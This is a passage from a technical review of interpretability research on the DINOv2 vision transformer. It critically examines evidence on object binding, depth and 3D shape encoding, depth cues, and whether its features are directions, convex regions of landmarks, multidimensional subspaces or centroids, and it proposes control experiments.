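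Singal attributes this decline to the model's features because it appeared with three types of probe. But all three were trained on pairs in which nearby patches were more likely to belong to the same object, so they could all have learned to use distance, even if the features linked distant patches of an object as well as nearby ones. Training the probes on same-object and different-object pairs with matching distances would remove this shortcut.

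The probability levels off at about 0.43, which Singal interprets as a signal that doesn't depend on distance. But his fit covers only pairs from the same object. If distant patches of different objects also score about 0.43, that level isn't evidence of binding.

Distance can't easily explain all of the results, though. Pawlowsky and colleagues found that location is as easy to read from MAE's features as from DINOv2's, yet MAE does poorly on the same-object test. Within the range where the signal is strong, DINOv2's features probably contain information about which patches belong to the same object.

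#### Does DINOv2 use it?

At layer 18 of DINOv2-L, Li and colleagues used the probe's matrix to extract the part of each patch's vector that seemed to encode binding, then shuffled these parts among the patches of each image. They trained new segmentation heads on the altered vectors. The overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 44.1% to 39.2% for categories and from 35.1% to 28.2% for individual objects. DINO's image-level loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675.

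In the reverse test, they replaced each patch's binding part with the average for its true object. The score for individual objects rose to 37.0%, while the score for categories fell slightly to 43.6%. One would expect this if the binding part helps to separate individual objects.

The evidence that DINOv2 itself uses this information is weaker. The extracted part may contain texture, category and position as well as binding, so shuffling it could do damage for reasons unrelated to binding. Li and colleagues don't report what happens when an equally large random part is shuffled, and they acknowledge that they haven't established a causal link to performance. Their replacement experiment also uses the true outlines, which adds information the model may not have had.

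A more specific test would swap the binding parts of the representations of two identical sheep and leave everything else unchanged. If the later layers use binding to select which patches to read from, a head patch of one sheep should attend more to the other's body after the swap. Swapping random parts of the same size should have much less effect.

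## Depth and three-dimensional shape

A photograph doesn't record distance. In a simple camera, an object of height $H$ at distance $Z$ produces an image of height

$$h = \frac{fH}{Z}$$

where $f$ is the focal length. Doubling both $H$ and $Z$ leaves $h$ unchanged, so a toy car near the lens can look the same as a real car far away. A model can estimate distance only from regularities in ordinary scenes, such as the usual size of a chair or the way floors recede towards the horizon.

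The claim that DINOv2 represents three-dimensional shape could refer to any of three abilities:

- Depth: a patch's vector indicates how far the surface is from the camera.
- Surface orientation: the vector indicates which way the surface faces. The usual measure is the surface normal, an arrow of length one at right angles to the surface.
- Correspondence: the same physical point has similar vectors in photographs taken from different places.

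A surface's orientation depends on how depth changes between neighbouring points, so accurate depth doesn't guarantee accurate orientation. Suppose a flat wall faces the camera from four metres away, and a model's depth estimates at points 10 cm apart are alternately 2 cm too large and 2 cm too small. The depth error is only 0.5%, but the estimated surface tilts by about 22 degrees between neighbouring points. If every estimate is instead half a metre too large, the depth error is 12.5%, but the estimated wall is still flat and facing the camera.

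### Early probing work

In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) tested all three abilities in frozen models, most base-sized. For depth and orientation, they trained a nonlinear probe that reads three layers at once, because they saw no reason for a model to encode these properties linearly. The test images were indoor scenes from NYUv2, a dataset recorded with a depth sensor, and objects in many poses from the NAVI dataset.

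DINOv2 did best on both tasks, and its depth maps showed details such as a cow's ear and the shape of a desk chair. CLIP and MAE produced blurry depth maps and seemed to rely on rough rules such as "floor pixels are close". Such rules work fairly well in rooms, where the bottom of the picture is usually near the camera, but less well for objects in varied poses. CLIP's orientation estimates looked plausible for rooms but were clearly wrong for objects.

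DINOv2 had an advantage on NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes, because Oquab and colleagues had used that dataset when selecting DINOv2's training images. But models that did well on rooms also did well on objects, so the selection probably doesn't fully explain DINOv2's result.

Models with good depth scores also tended to have good orientation scores (the correlations between single-view tasks were above 0.82). But DINOv2's errors on the two tasks were often in different places, with a correlation of only 0.37 across images and 0.13 across pixels.

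El Banani and colleagues tested correspondence without a probe, by matching each location in one photograph to the location with the most similar feature in the other. The models did well when the camera had moved only a little between photographs, but poorly when it had moved a lot. DINOv2's accuracy fell less sharply than that of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, but was still low for large changes. In photographs of chairs, Stable Diffusion often matched one leg to a different leg. A model can match one dog's ear to another's by recognising the part, but telling four similar legs apart requires some information about how the chair is turned.

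If a chair leg is two metres from one camera and five metres from another, a model that encodes distance from the camera should give the leg different vectors in the two photographs. Matching by similarity penalises this difference, so these failures don't show that the features lack depth information.

*Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025) avoids the problem by having a probe predict surface normals in one frame of reference shared by all the photographs, so the same wall has the same correct answer in each. The probe combines the photographs through self-attention and could do some of the matching itself, so the paper's claim that it merely reads out structure already in the features is too strong.

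### Eight dimensions out of 1,024

Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, looked at how many directions a depth probe needs. (This is a different group from the one that developed iBOT.) They studied large ViTs, which have 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per token, using NYUv2. Their method is as follows:

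1. Train a linear probe that gives each patch 256 scores, one for each of 256 ranges of depth.
2. Apply singular value decomposition to the probe's weights, $W = U\Sigma V^{\top}$. The columns of $V$ are directions in the patch's vector, ordered by how strongly the probe responds to them.
3. Keep only the part of each vector $x$ that lies along the first $k$ directions: $x' = V_k V_k^{\top}x$.
4. Give $x'$ to the same probe, without retraining it.

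The score is the share of pixels whose estimated and true depths differ by a factor of less than 1.25. If the true depth is 4 metres, an estimate between 3.2 and 5 metres counts as correct.

In DINOv2, eight dimensions did nearly as well as the full vector up to layer 11 but fell behind from about layer 12. With 64 dimensions, the scores stayed close to the full vector's at almost every layer.

Eight dimensions can be enough because each patch has only one depth to predict. Suppose a probe has access to the exact depth $z$ and gives the range centred on $c_b$ the score

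$$-(z-c_b)^2 = 2zc_b - c_b^2 - z^2$$

The term $z^2$ is the same for every range, so it cancels in the softmax, and $c_b^2$ is a constant that the probe can store. All 256 scores then depend on the patch only through the number $z$. Real features may need a few more directions, for example because depth is encoded differently in different kinds of scene. But some of the compression comes from the task and would appear in any model from which a linear probe can read depth.

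Zhou and colleagues interpret the early layers' compactness as a sign that DINOv2's training aligns geometry into a few directions. The early layers may instead contain only coarse information about depth, which needs few directions. The researchers give this second explanation for MAE, which reached over 98% of its own full score with 32 dimensions when the probe used four layers together. DINOv2 needed at least 64 dimensions, which they attribute to finer detail.

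The full linear probe for depth does best at layer 21, after the one for surface normals (layer 18) and before the one for segmentation (layer 24), so the change near layer 12 isn't a loss of depth information. Between layers 12 and 21, depth becomes easier to read while spreading over more than eight directions. The added directions probably hold details such as object boundaries, since the depth maps made from eight dimensions show mainly the layout of the room. Depth becomes harder to read only in the last few layers, as object categories become easier to read.

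Part of the gap may be an artefact. Setting the discarded directions to zero can remove a constant amount from the probe's scores, and the probe is not adjusted to compensate. Setting them to their average values instead would correct for this.

#### What the controls test

The same probe failed, getting fewer than 18% of pixels correct, both when it received $k$ random directions and when it received everything except the first $k$ directions. The random control was almost certain to fail, because eight random directions out of 1,024 preserve on average only 0.8% of the squared length of any direction the probe uses.

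The other control shows which directions this probe relies on, but other directions may also contain depth information. Suppose a patch's vector is $(z,\ z+e)$, where $z$ is the patch's depth and $e$ is noise. The best probe uses only the first number. Setting that number to zero makes the probe give the same answer for every patch, but a new probe could still estimate depth from the second number. Training a new probe on the remaining directions would show how much depth information they contain.

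The method also changes only what the probe receives, so it can't show whether DINOv2 itself uses these directions. The main directions are reproducible. Across three probes trained from different random starts, the first 16 directions spanned nearly the same subspace (similarity above 0.93 for DINOv2), but the later directions varied.

### How DINOv2 differs from iBOT and MAE

Zhou and colleagues also compared three kinds of probe. A linear probe and a small nonlinear network (MLP) each read one patch at a time, while the DPT decoder also combines information from different patches. All three read features from several layers. The table gives the percentage of pixels each probe predicted correctly.

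| Model | Linear probe | MLP | DPT decoder | Gain from linear to DPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L | 91.6 | 93.3 | 94.8 | 3.3 |
| iBOT-L | 82.0 | 83.8 | 85.2 | 3.3 |
| MAE-L | 60.3 | 63.9 | 70.2 | 9.9 |

MAE gains the most from the DPT decoder, so more of its depth information is spread across patches or encoded nonlinearly. iBOT's scores fall between those of DINOv2 and MAE, which fits the paper's description of it as intermediate, but it gains no more from the stronger probes than DINOv2 does. Depth information is about as accessible in iBOT's features as in DINOv2's, though there seems to be less of it.

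This comparison can't establish the paper's conclusion that the training objective determines how a model encodes geometry, especially for DINOv2 and iBOT. DINOv2 uses both of iBOT's losses, and it was trained on far more images, including some selected for their similarity to NYUv2.

The models also seem to differ in which layers supply the depth information. When a linear probe used layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 together, layers 12 and 18 accounted for 72% of its squared weights for DINOv2, 61% for MAE and 51% for iBOT. But these shares are a reliable guide to each layer's contribution only if the layers' features have similar scales, because the probe could get the same effect from vectors twice as long with a quarter of the squared weight.

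### Measuring angles from frozen features

Depth has a separate value at each pixel. Shkolnikov tested whether frozen features also contain measurements that describe a whole image. His main experiment used the same hand photographs and finger angles as his test of single attention heads. For image-only models, the linear probe received the average of the patch vectors from one layer.

He compared 14 models, including image-only models, models trained with captions, and the language models inside systems that answer questions about images. SigLIP 2 did best, with an $R^2$ of 0.559 and an average error of 6.1 degrees. DINOv3, CLIP, SigLIP and InternViT had nearly the same $R^2$. DINOv2-L came sixth, with an $R^2$ of 0.523 and an error of 6.4 degrees.

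DINOv2's rank is slightly uncertain because Shkolnikov chose the probe's settings using the test images. In a stricter test with nested cross-validation, its $R^2$ fell to 0.494, which put it seventh, behind Gemma 3. A version of DINOv2 with registers scored 0.541 on the original test.

The other tasks gave different rankings:

| Measurement | DINOv2-L ($R^2$) | Best model ($R^2$) | DINOv2's rank |
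|---|---|---|---|
| Finger angles | 0.523 | SigLIP 2 (0.559) | 6th of 14 |
| Head angle | 0.532 | DINOv3 (0.607) | 2nd of 3 |
| Object rotation | 0.728 | DINOv2 (0.728) | 1st of 5, no significant differences |
| Direction of gaze | 0.582 | DINOv3 (0.787) | 2nd of 5 |
| Camera focal length | 0.913 | Qwen's image encoder (0.939) | 3rd of 11 |

Averaging DINOv2's patches into one vector loses some of the information they contain. When a trained attention layer weighted the patches instead, DINOv2's score for head angle rose from 0.532 to 0.892. Faces fill only part of these photographs, so a plain average dilutes them with background. The high scores for focal length may come partly from the probe recognising which camera took each picture, since all the photographs in that test come from one hand dataset.

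A good score on finger angles is weak evidence that a model represents depth. CLIP came third on finger angles but did very poorly on depth in El Banani and colleagues' tests. A fist and an open hand have different outlines, so a model can distinguish them without encoding the distance of each fingertip. The two tasks also use different vectors, since a depth probe must predict a separate value for each location.

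In DINOv2-L, finger angles became steadily easier to decode up to layer 20 and slightly harder by layer 23. Depth was easiest to decode at a similar point, layer 21, so the last layers may favour categories over several kinds of geometry.

### Perspective, shadow and texture

These probes show how well depth can be read from DINOv2, but not which visual patterns it comes from. Fel and colleagues studied this with their sparse features, using the 100 that were most important to a linear depth probe. They changed photographs in five ways and recorded how each feature's activity changed:

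- a local median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, to suppress shadows
- blurring of the whole image, to remove fine detail
- a high-pass filter, which keeps rapid changes in brightness, to emphasise geometric patterns
- soft edge enhancement, to preserve outlines
- warping, to distort perspective.

When they plotted features with similar responses close together, three groups stood out:

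| Family | Manipulations that affect it most | Patterns in the photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | warping, high-pass filter | lines that converge or lead towards a vanishing point |
| Shadow | median filter | cast shadows and gradual changes in lighting |
| Texture frequency | blur, median filter | places where fine detail gives way to a smooth area |

The perspective family fits with the converging-line features that Thasarathan and colleagues found in DINOv2 but not in SigLIP. The other two families are harder to separate because the median filter removes both fine texture and small shadows. A feature therefore counts as a shadow feature largely because blurring the whole image affects it less. A more direct test would render the same scene with and without shadows, leaving every texture unchanged.

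Many of the 100 features responded to several manipulations and didn't fit neatly into one family. Fel and colleagues suggest that these features combine several cues. If so, they are the best candidates for a more general representation of depth. However, they could instead respond to any large change in the image.

### Depth cues or depth itself

A depth cue is a visible pattern that tends to vary with distance. People also use these cues to infer depth from a single photograph, so DINOv2's sensitivity to them doesn't rule out that it represents depth. The disagreement is over whether DINOv2 combines the cues into a common estimate or the probe does.

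Suppose three features give separate estimates of a patch's distance, $p$ from perspective, $s$ from shadows and $t$ from texture. A linear probe can compute

$$\hat{z} = \tfrac{1}{3}(p + s + t)$$

and predict depth well, even if nothing in DINOv2 ever adds the three together. The probe's weights still define a single direction in the feature space, so finding a "depth direction" doesn't settle the matter.

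*DepthCues* (Danier, Aygün and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on six depth cues separately. The tasks were to find the horizon, find a vanishing point, match shadows to objects, detect whether one object partly hides another, judge which of two objects is larger in reality, and judge depth from texture alone. In the texture task, a probe must predict which of two regions is closer on a flat textured surface that recedes from the camera. DINOv2 ranked among the top five models overall but was weak on texture.

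DINOv2 could do poorly on this task and still have Fel and colleagues' texture-frequency features. Those features respond to abrupt changes, such as a sharp object against a blurred background, while the task requires comparing how compressed the same texture looks at two places. A general representation of depth should work with either pattern, so the weak result is some evidence against one, although the textured surfaces were artificial images unlike most photographs.

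Models that did better on the cue tasks also tended to estimate depth better. The cue scores had little relation to ImageNet accuracy, so general model quality doesn't fully explain the pattern. But the correlation doesn't show that any of the models derives depth from the cues. Danier and colleagues tried to test this by fine-tuning DINOv2 on the six tasks. Its depth accuracy on NYUv2 fell slightly, from 87.8% to 87.1%. Combining the original and fine-tuned features raised it to 88.5%, a gain too small to show much about how DINOv2 works.

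There is strong evidence that DINOv2's features contain enough information to estimate depth from a single image, including details that a rule about floors and ceilings would miss. The evidence that the features use a common code for depth, shared by different cues, is much weaker, because in most of these tests the probe could combine the cues itself.

Training a probe on one depth cue and testing it on others would test whether DINOv2 has a common code for depth or represents each cue separately. An experimenter could render three sets of scenes with known distances, one where only perspective indicates depth, one where only shadows do, and one where only texture does. An object's type and position in the frame should be unrelated to its distance. If a linear probe trained on the perspective scenes also worked on the other two sets without retraining, DINOv2 would probably have a common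 code. If that probe failed but new probes trained on each set worked, DINOv2 would more likely represent the cues separately.

Even if DINOv2 has a common code for depth, it might not use it. The camera equation suggests a test, because if a chair's height in the image stays fixed and its distance doubles, its real height must double too. An experimenter could take the layer 12 vectors for a chair six metres away and copy their components in the depth subspace into the vectors for a chair that looks the same size but is three metres away. If the later layers use the code to work out size, a probe trained beforehand to predict real height from their output should then give a larger estimate for the nearer chair.

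The residual stream carries the edit forward, so the height probe might respond to it directly. Making the same edit just before the probe would measure this direct effect. If the edit at layer 12 had a clearly larger effect than this, and edits to random subspaces of the same dimension didn't, the later layers would probably be using depth to work out size.

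## Whether features are directions or regions

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and linear probes treat a feature as a direction. The more rabbit-like a patch is, the further its vector extends along the "rabbit" direction, with no upper limit. A feature could instead be a region, so that a patch counts as rabbit-like if its vector lies near a certain place. Fel and colleagues started from the first view, known as the linear representation hypothesis, and moved towards the second after examining the 32,000-entry dictionary they had learned from DINOv2-B.

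### Where the dictionary doesn't fit

According to the linear hypothesis, dictionary entries should be nearly orthogonal and activations should be sparse. The three position features that are active on every token already break the second rule. Fel and colleagues also report several oddities in how the entries are arranged:

- **Overlap.** About 95% of pairs of random directions in 768 dimensions have a cosine similarity between −0.07 and 0.07. The learned dictionary has more pairs with large similarities than a random one, although an ideal dictionary would have fewer.
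- **Opposite pairs.** Some entries point in almost exactly opposite directions. Examples include white and black shirts, and vertical and horizontal lines.
- **Uneven spread.** The singular values of the dictionary fall off quickly, so the entries crowd into part of the space and leave other parts nearly empty.
- **A weak link with use.** Features that are active together tend to point in similar directions, but only slightly (r = 0.28, or 8% of the variation).

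### Defending the linear view

The opposite pairs are the easiest to explain. An SAE's activations can't be negative, so it needs two entries to represent a property with two poles. A linear model that allowed negative values could use one direction, with 2 for a white shirt and −2 for a black one. Fel and colleagues describe the pairs as signed axes.

That explanation suits shirts better than lines, because a line can have any angle. Suppose the model represents a line at angle θ as (cos 2θ, sin 2θ). A horizontal line is then (1, 0), a vertical line is (−1, 0) and a 45° diagonal is (0, 1). The two opposite entries would be two points on a circle, and the feature would be two-dimensional. Checking where the model places diagonal lines would show which explanation is right. Fel, Kowal and Byun describe a code of this kind for curves in InceptionV1, an older convolutional network, in *Uncovering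 Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*.

The overlaps and the uneven spread may come from the data. DINOv2's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and an SAE lowers its error most by giving those directions more entries, as Fel and colleagues point out. Their SAE also requires every entry to be an average of real activations, so the entries are unevenly spread too. Random averages of the same activations would therefore be a fairer baseline than evenly spread random directions. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction before training the SAE would test the explanation directly.

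The correlation of 0.28 is hardly a misfit at all. Let $Z$ hold the feature activations, $D$ the dictionary entries and $A$ the tokens. Fel and colleagues compare $Z^{\top}Z$, which records how often features are active together, with $DD^{\top}$, which records how similar their directions are. They note that

$$\text{tr}\left(Z^{\top}Z\,DD^{\top}\right) = \lVert ZD\rVert_F^2 \approx \lVert A\rVert_F^2 > 0$$

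so any method that reconstructs activations linearly will tend to produce some positive relation. The linear hypothesis also doesn't predict a strong one, since it expects all pairs to be nearly orthogonal. The weak correlation counts mainly against the idea that features overlap because the model uses them together.

These results show that the dictionary isn't ideal, but DINOv2's features could still be directions. Fel and colleagues call their alternative a refinement of the linear hypothesis, and say they aren't claiming that their findings "contradict" it.

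### Mixtures of landmarks

The alternative is the Minkowski representation hypothesis. It describes a token as a sum of a few mixtures, each lying between landmark points (Fel and colleagues call them archetypes). The landmarks come in groups $T_1, T_2, \dots$, called tiles, and $S$ is the small set of tiles that a token uses:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S}\ \sum_{j \in T_i} z_{ij}\, a_j, \qquad z_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j \in T_i} z_{ij} = 1$$

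A token might combine a mixture of animals, a mixture of positions and a mixture of depths. The weights within each mixture must add up to one, so a token can become more like a rabbit only by becoming less like the other animals. But in an SAE, the rabbit and fox features can both be arbitrarily strong.

The mixtures of one tile's landmarks fill a convex shape, such as a triangle for three landmarks. Adding every point of one shape to every point of another gives their Minkowski sum. The idea that concepts are convex regions comes from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who proposed that if two things belong to a concept, anything on the straight line between them does too.

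Suppose vectors have two numbers and there are two tiles. The animal tile is a triangle with landmarks at rabbit (0, 0), fox (4, 0) and cat (0, 4). The position tile is a square, with bottom left at (0, 0), bottom right at (1, 0), top left at (0, 1) and top right at (1, 1). A patch that is half rabbit and half fox, halfway up the right edge of the photograph, has the vector

$$(2,\ 0) + (1,\ 0.5) = (3,\ 0.5)$$

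The possible vectors fill a pentagon with corners (0, 0), (5, 0), (5, 1), (1, 5) and (0, 5). The rabbit landmark is the zero vector, so no direction represents "rabbit", but it is as valid a landmark as the others.

The same vector could also be (3, 0) + (0, 0.5), a patch on the left edge that is three quarters fox. With 768 dimensions, the tiles could occupy separate dimensions, which would remove this ambiguity. But the square is itself the sum of a horizontal and a vertical segment, so we still couldn't tell from the activations whether the model has one tile for position or separate tiles for row and column. Fel and colleagues argue that the activations of a single layer generally don't determine the tiles, and suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to find them.

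### Why attention produces such sets

The main theoretical argument for the hypothesis starts from the fact that an attention head averages value vectors. Because the output matrix is linear, it can go inside the average:

$$W_O \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j = \sum_j a_{ij}\,(W_O v_j)$$

The output is therefore a weighted average of the points $W_O v_j$ and always lies within the convex shape they enclose. If the points are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the output is (1, 1), which is inside the triangle.

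The layer adds the outputs of its 12 heads:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{12}\sum_j a_{ij}^{h}\, W_O^{h} v_j^{h}\ \in\ \bigoplus_{h=1}^{12} \text{conv}\left\{W_O^{h} v_j^{h}\right\}$$

conv means the smallest convex shape containing the points, and ⊕ is the Minkowski sum. Each head contributes one point from its own shape, so the total lies in the Minkowski sum of these shapes. Applying another linear map, with or without an added constant, moves the landmarks but doesn't change their weights.

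Fel and colleagues also prove that the outputs can fill the whole sum if every head can produce any set of weights. DINOv2-B doesn't meet this condition because a query has only 64 numbers. For a given image, its scores can vary in at most 64 independent ways, while arbitrary weights on 261 tokens would need 260. So for DINOv2-B, the proof shows only that the outputs lie within the sum.

### What the argument leaves open

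The theorem holds for any softmax attention, even in an untrained network, so it can't be evidence about what DINOv2 has learned.

The hypothesis also needs landmarks that stay the same across images, since otherwise "rabbit" would have no lasting place in the space. The theorem's landmarks are the value vectors of one image's tokens, so they change from image to image. In a photograph of a rabbit on a lawn, a head's landmarks come from the patches of fur and grass, and a photograph of a cat on a sofa gives a different set. The theorem also doesn't explain why a token would use only a few tiles. If each head is a tile, all 12 are active for every token.

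The residual stream also includes the token's starting vector and the outputs of the feedforward blocks, which aren't weighted averages of anything in the image. Layer normalisation is a further complication, because it rescales each token by an amount that depends on the token. Fel and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that many normalisation layers become fixed maps once training ends. Layer normalisation, however, still computes a new scale for each token after training.

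Fixed landmarks could come from training instead. DINOv2's losses compare tokens with two lists of about 128,000 prototypes, and Fel and colleagues suggest that this encourages tokens to become mixtures of prototypes. The losses may encourage this, but they don't require it, because a small nonlinear network transforms the tokens before the comparison, and a token can match several prototypes well without being their average.

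### The evidence from DINOv2

Fel and colleagues tested the Minkowski account on the last layer of DINOv2-B, using ImageNet photographs. They first moved in a straight line from one token to another and measured the distance to the nearest real token along the way. The line quickly left the region where real tokens lie, while paths that went from each token to a neighbouring one stayed close to it. They interpret this difference as support for the account.

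Such paths stay close to real tokens by construction, but the straight lines are a problem for the hypothesis because a Minkowski sum of convex shapes is itself convex. If DINOv2's activations filled a single sum of this kind, a straight line between any two of them would stay inside it, as in the pentagon. The hypothesis can still hold if different tokens use different tiles, because the activations then form many overlapping sums, which together needn't be convex. But the linear hypothesis predicts the same result. If two tokens have eight features each and share none, the point halfway between them has sixteen features at half strength, which no real token may resemble.

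The second test used archetypal analysis, which is the Minkowski hypothesis with only one tile. This method finds a few landmarks, each a weighted average of the tokens, such that every token is close to a weighted average of the landmarks. With ten landmarks per image, it reconstructed the tokens with less error than the SAE did, even though the SAE has 32,000 entries and fewer restrictions on how it combines them.

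The comparison is uneven, however, because archetypal analysis chose new landmarks for every image, whereas the SAE used one dictionary for all of them. For each image, archetypal analysis uses 7,680 numbers to describe ten landmarks and 2,610 for the weights of 261 tokens, or 10,290 in total. The SAE describes the same image with eight dictionary indices and eight strengths per token, or 4,176 numbers.

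PCA would be a better comparison. Any ten landmarks lie in a flat space of at most nine dimensions, and PCA finds the nine-dimensional flat space that best fits an image's tokens, so it always reconstructs them at least as well as ten landmarks do. The success of archetypal analysis shows that the tokens of one image vary in few dimensions. Archetypal analysis would have to do nearly as well as PCA with nine components to show that the tokens also lie between landmarks. Testing whether the landmarks are the same across images would require learning them from one set of photographs and using them to reconstruct another.

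In the third test, the researchers recorded which landmarks the tokens used together and sorted the landmarks into clusters. The sorted table had bright blocks along its diagonal, as expected if landmarks belong to tiles. Sorting similar rows together tends to create blocks even in random data, so the result needs a comparison with shuffled weights. In the same paper, the SAE's features showed no such clear groups.

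Fel and colleagues call these results "preliminary evidence rather than definitive proof" and say that other geometries could produce the same patterns. The direct tests mostly show that an image's tokens lie in a low-dimensional, probably curved set.

### Pushing a feature hard

The two views differ more clearly about what happens when an experimenter strengthens a feature. If features are directions, the natural edit is

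$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

where a larger $\alpha$ means more of the feature. If features are landmarks, the edit replaces some of the tile's current mixture $p$ with the landmark $a$:

$$x' = x + t\,(a - p), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

At $t = 1$ the token has reached the landmark, and pushing further takes it away again. The table shows what happens to the half-fox patch from the pentagon as an experimenter pushes it towards fox:

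| Size of push | Vector | Score from a linear fox probe | According to the landmark view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 0.5) | 3 | half fox |
| 1 | (4, 0.5) | 4 | three quarters fox |
| 2 | (5, 0.5) | 5 | all fox |
| 4 | (7, 0.5) | 7 | outside the pentagon |

A linear probe's output keeps rising as an activation moves further along the probe's direction, whether features are directions or regions. To tell which view is correct, the experimenter has to look at how the model's later layers respond to the same movement.

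Fel and colleagues suggest that landmarks could explain why, in studies of other models, strengthening SAE features stops helping or starts to do harm. They present this as an implication of their hypothesis, not as a result about DINOv2. Layer normalisation would also produce a plateau. When $\alpha$ is very large, $d$ dominates the vector, so after rescaling, the later layers receive nearly the same input even if $\alpha$ increases further. The linear hypothesis is also consistent with harm from a strong push, because the later layers never received such inputs in training.

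The landmark view adds a prediction about where the useful range ends. A patch that is a quarter fox should need a push of 3, and one that is three quarters fox should need a push of 1. Both should end at the same place in the animal tile. An experimenter could estimate the fox landmark from one set of photographs, push patches from other photographs towards it, and check whether the model's response peaks there.

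### Features with several dimensions

A feature can also be a region without having landmarks at its corners. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, propose that each feature occupies a small subspace, in which the tokens may trace a curve or a curved surface. Their block-sparse featurizer resembles an SAE, but groups its directions into blocks:

$$x \approx \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g$$

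Here $D_g$ contains the directions of block $g$, and $z_g$ contains one positive, negative or zero coefficient for each direction. Most block featurizers keep only the blocks with the largest $\lVert z_g\rVert$. The length of $z_g$ indicates how strongly the feature is present, and its direction indicates which version of the feature it is. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes an SAE as building activations from rays and a block featurizer as building them from subspaces.

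This view could also explain the overlapping entries in DINOv2's dictionary. An SAE can cover a curved feature only by placing many directions along the curve, and neighbouring directions will be similar. The overlapping entries would then be fragments of one feature.

On artificial data made by adding points from known curves and surfaces, a single block recovered 93–97% of the variance of each component, compared with about 53% for an SAE. The researchers built the data to match their method's assumptions, so this result shows that the method works when the hypothesis is true. In DINOv3, they found that features typically had two to four dimensions. A block's stable rank (its effective number of dimensions) rarely exceeded 4, even when the block had room for 16. One block covered arches, and the position within the block changed smoothly from the foot of an arch to the top.

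*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) gives reasons for caution about those dimensions. In the paper's own artificial data, block featurizers also beat SAEs (0.77 against 0.36 in average $R^2$), although grouping the SAE's entries after training raised its score to as much as 0.65. But one block sometimes combined up to three separate one-dimensional features, so a block with three dimensions isn't necessarily one three-dimensional concept. Single features were also sometimes split among several blocks, as most were in DINOv3 and CLIP.

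The shape of the activations inside a block helps distinguish these cases. Three unrelated features that are rarely active together would produce three lines, while one continuous feature would produce a connected cloud. Fel, Kowal and Byun report that DINOv3's blocks usually contain connected clouds. This favours multidimensional features, but separate features that are often active together could also produce a cloud.

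### Directions among centroids

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, keep the idea that features are directions but look for them in different vectors. Their objection to ordinary activations is that a direction can encode a property that the rest of the network ignores. They replace each activation with a centroid, which describes what part of the network does to that activation. For a component $f$ with input $x$, entry $l$ of the centroid is

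$$\mu_l = \sum_k \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_l}$$

Entry $l$ of the centroid is the rate at which the sum of the outputs changes as input $l$ increases. Suppose $f$ has two outputs, $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. At the inputs (2, 1) and (4, 2), both outputs are positive and the centroid is (2, −1). At (1, 2), the second output is zero and the centroid is (1, 0).

A network made of piecewise-linear functions divides its input space into regions and applies one linear formula in each. Each centroid depends only on its region, so a direction among centroids describes how regions are related. Transformers like DINOv2 use smooth functions, so this description is only approximate for them. The centroids hypothesis and the Minkowski hypothesis can both be true, since activations could be mixtures of landmarks while centroids line up along directions.

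The clearest support comes from a small network that classified pictures of clothing that the researchers had coloured. A linear probe could decode the colour from the activations even when the colour was random and useless for the task, but it could decode the colour from the centroids only to the extent that colour helped predict the class.

Walker and colleagues trained SAEs on activations and on centroids from the last feedforward block of DINOv2 and DINOv3, using a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For DINOv2, linear probes classified test images better from the centroid features, and more of the centroid dictionary was active on those images. Classification results were similar on ten dog breeds. When the researchers retrieved images with similar active features, both dictionaries returned dogs of the right breed, but only the centroid dictionary consistently returned dogs with their heads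 in the same position. Computing centroids took 8.7 seconds, compared with 7.8 for activations.

These results suggest that centroids are useful, but they don't establish that DINOv2 uses the features found in them. A centroid is a nonlinear function of the activation, so the classifier may benefit from the extra computation. The centroid is also based on the sum of the outputs, in which opposite effects can cancel. If the outputs are $x_1$ and $-x_1$, the centroid is zero although both depend on $x_1$. This matters in DINOv2 because the layer normalisation after the last block subtracts the average of a token's values, which removes that sum, apart from the effect of the learned scaling factors.

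Walker and colleagues also compared dictionaries between models. Most centroid features in DINOv2 had a close match in DINOv3, but for many activation features the best match had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, and they conclude that these features are spurious. However, nothing in training makes the two models use the same axes, so the same feature can point in different directions in each. The high similarity of the centroids also needs a control, because if the researchers included the connection that adds a block's input to its output, every centroid in both models contains the vector (1, 1, …, 1), which would make unrelated features look alike. Subtracting each model's average centroid before training the SAEs would remove this shared part.

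Using the last block also limits what the comparison can show about unused properties, because almost nothing in DINOv2 comes after it. Centroids for the stretch from layer 6 to the output would cover six layers of computation, any of which might not use a property that a probe can read at layer 6.
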